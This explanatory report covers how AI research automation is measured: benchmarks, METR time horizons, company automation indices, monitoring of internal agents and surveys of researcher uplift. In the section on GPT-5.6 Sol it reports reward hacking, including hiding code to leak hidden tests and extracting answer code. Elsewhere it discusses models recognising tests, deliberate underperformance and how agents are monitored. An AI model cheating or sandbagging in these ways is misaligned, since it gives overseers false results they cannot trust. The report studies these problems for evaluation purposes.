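Researchers have many tests for the engineering side of AI research, fewer for running experiments and hardly any for choosing what to study. The tests also go out of date quickly. Several that looked difficult in 2024 no longer distinguish between the best models, and in 2026 METR ran short of tasks hard enough for its time horizon measure, the best known of this kind.

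### How a research benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. To compare AI systems with researchers, its designers must find people to attempt the same tasks and decide how much time and compute each side gets. The time limit alone can determine which side scores higher. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven open-ended problems such as making a program run faster on an AI chip. With two hours each, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

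OpenAI published two other early benchmarks, MLE-bench and PaperBench, with quite different designs.

| Benchmark | Task | Score | Human comparison | Time limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | Seven machine-learning engineering problems | Improvement over the starting code, relative to a strong reference solution | 61 experts, eight hours per attempt | Varied, up to eight hours per attempt |
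| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where entrants build models to fit a dataset | Share of competitions with a medal-level result | The original entrants | 24 hours per competition |
| PaperBench (2025) | Reproducing 20 research papers without the authors' code | Share of points on a detailed checklist, which another AI marks | Doctoral-level researchers, on a few of the papers | 12 hours per paper |

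At launch, the best agent on MLE-bench reached medal level in about 17% of the competitions, and the best on PaperBench earned 21% of the points. These scores are now largely outdated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists MLE-bench, PaperBench and RE-Bench among the benchmarks with rapidly improving results, but finds it unclear how directly the gains translate into higher productivity. METR still uses the RE-Bench problems as part of a larger set of tasks.

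Rapid improvement leads to saturation, where systems all score near the top of a test and it can no longer distinguish the better ones. CORE-Bench, for example, gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and checks whether it can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Scores on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source software, rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. The highest achievable score is often below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or impossible to solve, so when a model stops improving at 93%, the remaining questions may be flawed.

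### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed scoring AI models in human working time, a measure with no built-in maximum. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models.

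METR first determines how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can under the same instructions as the AI. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where reliable timings are missing, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

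It then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work step by step, and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model found a loophole. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

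*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with *h* at 16 hours and *k* at 1 has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require a great many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

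A time horizon measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, but people often mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. Anthropic made this mistake when it wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

A horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The average isn't much use to a researcher whose work consists mostly of the kind of task GPT-5 always fails at.

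### Running out of tasks

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, its 80% horizon was about four hours, which is easier to measure because it depends on shorter tasks.

When a model succeeds at nearly every task, few failures show where the curve should fall, so the estimated 50% horizon depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

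The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but people have to do them first to show how long they take. If five professionals each spend 160 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 800 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and some of the five may not finish. It is therefore tempting to estimate the times instead.

The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much uncertainty about human times affects the results. METR's original analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. If ten people try a task, and four finish in about six hours while six give up, METR records about six hours, although most people would evidently need longer. Accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR also expects an error in the other direction, because its contractors lack the background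 knowledge of a professional on the project and so take longer.

ErnestScribbler found that if all the human task times were wrong by about as much as people differ from each other, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time is much more reliable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that halves every task's estimated length also halves every horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, long tasks would look too short, and horizons would really be growing faster than the chart shows.

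Horizons double about every four months, so a factor of 2.3 is equivalent to roughly five months of progress. This uncertainty matters a great deal for judging what a particular model can do today, but much less for a forecast several years ahead.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so the times people take to complete tasks, which were the weakest part of the old method, now matter even more.

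Other estimates of long horizons come from extrapolation. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. This estimate assumes that the earlier relation between the index and the horizon still holds in a range where nobody has reliably measured horizons.

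### Three scores for one model

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

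METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the horizon to over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The set contains few long tasks, and these largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that excluding the cheating runs also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The tasks take people up to about a day, so the 270-hour figure comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the data to the point where it crosses 50%.

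Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loophole had been closed. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work. The lowest of the three figures seems the most useful for automated research, because an agent that exploits an experiment's scoring produces a false result, which someone has to catch before it goes into the next model. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of Sol.

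Undetected cheating still counts as success, so every published horizon depends on how well the reviewers did their job.

### Two tests at Anthropic

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. The code must still pass fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

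The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not mean training real models 52 times as fast. It considers the comparison with earlier models and with people more informative. That is reasonable, but the human figure covers only one working day. On RE-Bench, people gained more than agents from extra time, and in METR's comparison on the contest to speed up language-model training, agents soon stalled while people kept improving. Nobody has reported how fast a skilled person could make Anthropic's code in a month.

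The company's other test measures judgement. Anthropic took real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

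These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when the researcher has gone wrong and 20% of the time when the researcher's next step is strong. Its suggestions would then be better more than half the time overall only if researchers went wrong in over two thirds of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is good evidence that Claude's suggestions have improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

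Both tests cover single steps. Anthropic has also given agents a complete project, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model performed only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of agents, which formed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

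The result is impressive, although the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. That failure would matter more to a researcher than the last few points of the score, but it could not be seen from the score. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so this was still what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement.

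### Research without an answer key

Tests are much harder to design when nobody can specify in advance what a good result looks like. One option is to have people who have already studied the question judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using research questions from then-unpublished papers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

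The authors know these questions better than any outside reviewer could, though they may favour their own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step and still produce research that specialists reject. None of the automatic scores above can detect this kind of failure.

METR's November update found similar weaknesses. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The test-design result matters more for recursive self-improvement, because useful tests provide the outside signal that Salvaggio says a loop needs, and people have to design them if AI systems can't.

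In September, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on a mixture of such tasks to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. The five tasks included a budget version of the training contest and a set of conceptual arguments. METR had ten business days of access, which is enough for this kind of task but far too short to watch a model carry out a research project that takes people months. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

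### Known answers and recognisable tests

A test's answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Research benchmarks are especially vulnerable because designers like to use real problems, whose solutions end up on the internet. Former Kaggle entrants, for example, have published many of their solutions. When OpenAI released MLE-bench, it checked for contamination by rewriting the Kaggle competition descriptions to make them less recognisable, and found little difference in the scores. That result applies to models from 2024. Later models have been trained on newer data, which may include discussions of the benchmark itself.

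To prevent models from training on its tasks, METR keeps some of them private and tests open models only through providers that store no data. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers, but that works only until the papers are published. New questions are expensive, and changing them makes scores hard to compare from year to year.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. Girit, Hariharan and Shor examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They reported in METR's *Notes* in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. This is mainly a problem for alignment tests, where a model could behave well because it knows someone is watching. In a capability test, a model might deliberately do badly, for instance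 if a high score would lead to restrictions. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily do this, but the ability removes one reason to assume that it couldn't.

Contamination and undetected cheating raise scores, while deliberate underperformance lowers them, so a test result alone doesn't establish an upper or lower limit on what a model can do.

### From a high score to automated research

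A model that scores well on a coding benchmark can do a kind of work that researchers need, but the work may still not be good enough to use. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review solutions by recent AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench that automatically checks whether code works. The maintainers, who also have to look after the code they accept, would have rejected about half of the solutions, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. METR cautions that better instructions or human feedback might have made more of them acceptable.

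The gap seems to be larger for research inside companies, where Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the difference is that METR's two-hour tasks are based on what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project might be much faster. Real tasks are also messier, and METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

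Scores have risen fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress on other tasks may not have. Automatic scoring makes it easier both to train models on a task and to test them on it, so benchmarks tend to cover the work at which AI is improving fastest. An average over benchmarks will therefore overstate progress on the rest of the research process.

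Chan and colleagues point out that most current benchmarks test software engineering and not the other stages. They found little data on how much AI helps with monitoring large training runs, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has since reported a 79% success rate for its agents on such tasks. Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. This ability is useful, but someone must first come up with both ideas and decide that the benchmark is worth improving on.

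How much this gap matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, the existing tests cover much of what matters, and a model with no talent for choosing problems could still speed up research a lot. Anthropic also thinks judgement may be a skill that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. However, even incremental research requires people to choose which of many possible fixes to try with limited compute, and a fast engineer who works on the wrong problem mostly wastes that compute.

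It may take a year to tell whether a model chose a good research direction, and by then the company will have replaced that model several times. Evaluators can get results sooner by using small decisions, as Anthropic did, or questions that people have already answered, as Kirgis and colleagues did. But neither approach requires a model to decide what a laboratory should work on for the next year.

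## How much of the research work AI does inside companies

A company can study what AI contributes to its research without relying on tests, because it already keeps records of who wrote each piece of code, which jobs ran on its chips and how much it spent on staff. Outsiders rarely see these records. In October 2026, Perrigo wrote in TIME (*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*) that a new report offered "a rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a few figures, but the figures measure different things.

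### Who wrote the code

Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in early 2026 that AI generated 50% of Google's new code, Chan and colleagues report. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% refers to merged code, which engineers have accepted into the company's shared codebase. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. However, the technology site The Decoder gave the figure as over 90% in its headline about Anthropic's essay.

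The share of code lines that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work, because some lines take far more effort than others. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. Changing a flag may take one line of code, so a thousand-line test file that Claude writes in ten minutes would count a thousand times as much. Line counts can also leave out people's most valuable work. A researcher who abandons a hopeless project might save her team months of effort without writing any code.

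AI also adds code that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024. People could therefore have written more code than before even as their share fell from nearly all of it to a fifth. But Anthropic says only that Claude's share is more than 80%, and if it is above about 87.5%, people wrote less code than in 2024.

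Authorship can be unclear too. Chan and colleagues note that people and AI often write parts of the same output, so companies may need software to track who wrote what. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for labelling AI-written code. Labels would not show quality, however, and a line count would give AI and human code equal weight even if one were worse. Anthropic's staff don't all agree, but many think Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

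### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The first measurement is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code. It uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement.

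The upper half of the scale matters most here. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, as Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person.

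Anthropic examines internal records, such as Slack messages, to find out what work its staff and models are doing. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July 2026 the company sampled 20% of the activity each week, and an agent based on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models also made the ratings.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two thirds or more was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

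"Leads" is a confusing name for AL4 because the leader of a research project normally decides what to investigate, but at AL4 a person still supplies the prompt. A company could reach AL4 on all of its tasks while people set the entire research agenda. METR's November report on Anthropic is consistent with this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used the models largely as research assistants.

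Steady progress could explain the index's rapid rise. Suppose the autonomy of Anthropic's tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. If the average is 2.84, about 1% of tasks reach AL4. If the average rises to 3.68, 26% reach AL4 and 91% reach AL3, much like Anthropic's August figures. Another rise of the same size would put 85% at AL4. The bell curve is invented, but the share of tasks above any threshold will tend to rise fastest when most tasks are near it. So neither the jump to 26% nor an even larger one next time would show that autonomy itself is accelerating. Publishing the average level alongside the share would make the trend easier to judge.

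Anthropic also compared July's tasks with January's and found no increase in entirely new tasks that people were doing, TecnoAndroid reports. This check is useful because the index could overstate automation if it tracked only old tasks while people moved on to new ones. The result is also some evidence against the expanding-pie model, which predicts that new human tasks will keep appearing, but it covers only six months at one company.

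The opposite problem arises when AI does work that nobody would have done without it. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If a team of 48 people did a month of research without AI while Claude made these fixes, the month would contain four person-years of human work and four of AI work, measured by the time people would need. AI would have done half the work, but the team would have done only as much as it would have done anyway. If each task counts equally, AI's share could be quite different, depending on whether the 800 fixes count as one task or 800. Two companies could both report that AI leads 26% of their work and mean very different things, unless they weight the work the same way.

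Using Claude as the rater can also bias the index. If Claude consistently overrates its own contribution, the index will be too high, though it may still show the direction of change. If newer versions of Claude rate more generously than older ones, the index will also overstate growth. The records probably overrepresent AI's work, because agents log nearly everything they do, while a person who solves a problem on a walk may leave only a short message about it. Anthropic could test for both rating errors by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor its metrics.

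Anthropic also uses Claude to judge success in Claude Code, where a session counts as a success if Claude decides that the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. By this measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Because Claude judges both this measure and the previous one, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic also reports that its staff have been correcting Claude or taking over from it less often for a year. This is better evidence because it concerns what people did, although part of the decline could come from staff checking less carefully.

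### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI describes its progress by the kind of worker AI could replace. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the company to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to jacobbrooke95 (2026). The intern would use hundreds of thousands of AI chips. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. By November, OpenAI claimed "strong progress" towards the second goal, according to The Indian Express.

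Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 80 out of 100 such tasks, they would complete fewer than 40 of them alone. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim to have an AI intern, but the interventions limit how much time the system saves. Because an intervention could be a one-sentence hint or an afternoon of debugging, the hours people spend on interventions would be more informative than the number of tasks that needed one.

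Naam finds flat results in OpenAI's data on real research tasks, while the index at Anthropic rises steeply. Both could be right, because they cover different companies and use different measures. An automation share depends partly on how much work people choose to delegate, so it can keep rising after the models stop getting better at the tasks, as staff learn what they can safely hand over. Success on real tasks is a better measure of what the models can do than an automation share, which better reflects how a company uses them.

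### The fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues argue that no single number can track the automation of AI research, and propose fourteen metrics that could compensate for each other's weaknesses. Five of them require experiments:

- AI's scores on research tasks
- comparisons between people, AI systems and teams of both
- trials of whether a company's safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research
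- tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or deception
- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance

Two of the metrics use surveys to measure how much staff think AI helps them and what part AI plays in high-stakes decisions. Three monitor daily work by tracking how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The last four cover the organisation as a whole: its headcount, its use of compute, the share of its research spending that goes to compute, and what it lets AI do without human approval.

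How researchers spend their time is perhaps the most direct of these measures. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking it with software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. As automation increases, people should spend less time writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, and more time instructing AI and reviewing its work, but a change in company priorities could cause the same shift. The software would also miss time spent thinking about a problem away from the office, and it wouldn't measure mental effort, which can be greater for an hour of reviewing AI output than for an hour of coding. Review time could fall because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because people have stopped looking for them, so a drop is especially hard to interpret.

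Headcount may rise at first, because while AI still needs people to choose research directions, each researcher can direct more work and is more valuable to hire. It should eventually fall, since a few researchers with AI could do the work of many. Funding, the labour market and changes of strategy also affect headcount. Chan and colleagues would leave staff who build products on top of existing models out of the count, and would also track the spread of individual performance. If AI helps some researchers far more than others, the gap between their results should widen. Salaries, research budgets and code contributions could measure performance, but they all poorly capture research that shows no results for months before a breakthrough.

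### Where the chips and money go

Automation should also shift compute towards internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. A growing company uses more compute for everything, so Chan and colleagues compare internal inference with inference for customers. If internal inference grows faster, AI is probably taking on more research. However, changes in customer demand can also change the ratio, even when research stays the same. A new method that lets agents run on less compute could even reduce internal inference while the agents do more work.

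AI-driven work probably used no more than about half of Anthropic's AI R&D compute during one week in July 2026. Mint reports that safety work took about 6% of all the company's AI R&D compute that week, and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. If AI-driven R&D had used much more than half of the total, its safety work alone would have taken more than 6% of the total. This estimate assumes that Anthropic calculated both figures in the same way. A few weeks later, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's R&D work. The shares differ so much partly because a task can involve AI without counting as AI-driven, and because some tasks use far more compute than others.

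Soni notes that the 6% is conservative, because Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Safety research can also take a lot of people's time without much compute, so the figure is a poor measure of the company's overall effort on safety.

The capital share of research spending is easier to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

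This measure should rise as companies spend less on people and more on AI that does their work. But it also rises when a company buys more chips. The hypothetical company below starts by spending $400 million on research staff and $600 million on compute, with no other costs.

| Case | Staff | Compute | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | $400 million | $600 million | 60% |
| Company doubles its chips for a larger training run; people do the same work as before | $400 million | $1,200 million | 75% |
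| AI replaces half the staff, using existing chips | $200 million | $600 million | 75% |
| AI replaces half the staff, and the price of compute halves | $200 million | $300 million | 60% |

In the second case, the capital share rises by 15 percentage points without any automation. In the third, it rises by the same amount because AI has replaced half the staff. In the fourth, AI replaces just as many people, but the capital share stays the same because compute has become cheaper.

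Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how the company uses its compute. In the second case the extra compute goes into training, while in the third more of it runs AI for the company's own research. Staff spending would also separate these two cases, but only because the company cut jobs. If a company automated research and hired more people, the breakdown of compute would be needed to detect the automation. The breakdown would also help with Cunningham and colleagues' estimates of feedback strength, which depend on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. The capital share combines that spending with spending on training and experiments.

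### Decisions and permissions

AI could write all of a company's code while people made every important decision. To measure AI's role in those decisions, Chan and colleagues propose a short survey each time a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run, dividing compute between teams or releasing a model. Staff would report whether AI suggested the options, provided analysis, drafted the documents, raised risks that changed the outcome, or made recommendations that people adopted largely unchanged. Automation should increase AI's involvement, but so could the spread of ordinary office software, since a manager who has already decided may still ask AI to write the memo. The most useful measure is therefore how often people adopt AI's recommendations without significant changes. Staff may understate this to protect their reputations, and even honest answers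 don't show whether the decisions were good.

Permission lists record what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing the code of live products, starting training runs or opening sensitive data. Companies will probably allow more of these actions as automation increases, but they might also loosen the rules because their monitoring has improved or because approvals are slowing down a project. Practice can also differ from the written rules if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Sarma and colleagues also warn that AI systems doing research have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of later systems.

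On a permission list, "requires approval" could mean approval by another AI, as Anthropic's oversight figures illustrate. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic checks, and only about 50 a week reached a person.

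A low rate of blocked actions is hard to interpret by itself, because the agents may rarely do anything wrong or the monitor may miss most of what they do wrong. The sabotage trials that Chan and colleagues propose could help distinguish the two. A low rate in normal work would be more reassuring if the monitor caught nearly every agent instructed to sabotage an experiment, and worrying if it caught only half. Chan and colleagues would also be concerned if AI's part in major decisions grew while defects in its work became more common.

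Most of these metrics describe automation that has already happened, and they may change very little when further automation has its largest effect on progress. Suppose people's only remaining job is to choose research directions, which accounts for 3% of the work at a company. If that job limits the pace of everything else, automating it could speed up progress enormously, but an automation index would rise only from 97% to 100%.

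## How much faster AI makes researchers

Measuring uplift directly would require comparing a researcher's work with AI to what she would have done in the same week without it. Nobody can observe the week without AI, so every uplift figure depends on an estimate of it. The three ways to estimate it are asking people, comparing their output before and after they adopt AI, and running randomised trials in which chance decides when a person may use AI. Results from 2026 range from almost no gain to a fourfold gain, and a self-report from Anthropic late in the year was as high as twelvefold.

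People also mean different things by uplift. One measure is serial labour acceleration, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply to the fourfold figure that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview. It is how much faster employees would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for a company to be indifferent between that speed-up and keeping AI. A second measure is how many extra employees the company would need instead of faster ones. Matching a fourfold speed-up would take more than four times the staff. A third is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The same company could truthfully report 1.5 for one of these measures and 4 for another.

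### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 hours for the part AI helps with and 20 for the rest. The researcher finishes the whole job about 3.6 times as fast, and the share of her time spent on work AI doesn't help with rises from 20% to about 70%.

If AI does 80 hours of a 100-hour research project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, a 3.6-fold gain. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the same tasks further can't raise the total gain above fivefold, because the other 20 hours of work remain. But if AI also made that work twice as fast, the project would take 18 hours, a 5.6-fold gain. A modest improvement in AI's research judgement could therefore speed up researchers more than any further improvement in its coding.

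The same arithmetic can be used to check large claims. For a fourfold gain, 100 hours of work must shrink to 25. If AI makes some tasks ten times as fast, those tasks must have taken up about 83 of the original 100 hours. Few researchers spend that much of their week on code and routine experiments, so AI would also have to help a great deal with reading, discussing and deciding what to try.

Benchmark results alone aren't enough to calculate how much AI speeds up researchers. According to METR (2026), converting a time horizon into a speed-up also requires knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. People may need to intervene half as often with a model that has twice the time horizon, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

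### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

So far the researcher has done the same tasks with and without AI, but in practice the tasks change. Say she spends 38 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project and does what would have taken 50 hours without AI. In the other two hours she has AI build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI the week's work would have taken 90 hours, so she can honestly say AI made her 2.25 times as fast.

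But she would never have spent 40 hours on the dashboard. If it helps the project about as much as four hours of her unaided work would, she has produced 54 hours' worth of research in 40 hours, an uplift of 1.35. The dashboard accounts for most of the difference between the two figures, though it took only 5% of her week.

The same thing happens at METR, where staff have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, which would have taken an estimated four years of human work, inflate a measure of speed in the same way. A measure of speed can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out the value of projects that would have been impossible without AI.

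### Asking people

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR also asked three questions about value, including how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The median answers to these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

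These answers are only beliefs. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about earlier research in which people overestimated their gains from AI. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

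In a narrower survey from March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most dashboards. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

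Redwood Research doesn't. Its own guess, which it describes as low in confidence and precision, is a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it came to believe the fourfold figure, it would halve its forecast of the time until AI reaches parity with people in AI research, from five years to two and a half. Redwood's main complaint was that Anthropic had published such a dramatic number without the exact question or any account of how seriously staff had taken it. (Anthropic gave more detail with its next model.)

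METR recommends surveying managers and productivity researchers, who have to judge what spending on AI achieves. Redwood would rather survey employees who understand the different definitions and follow AI forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample. These employees would answer the right question, but they may share a view of how fast AI is advancing and adjust their answers to fit it.

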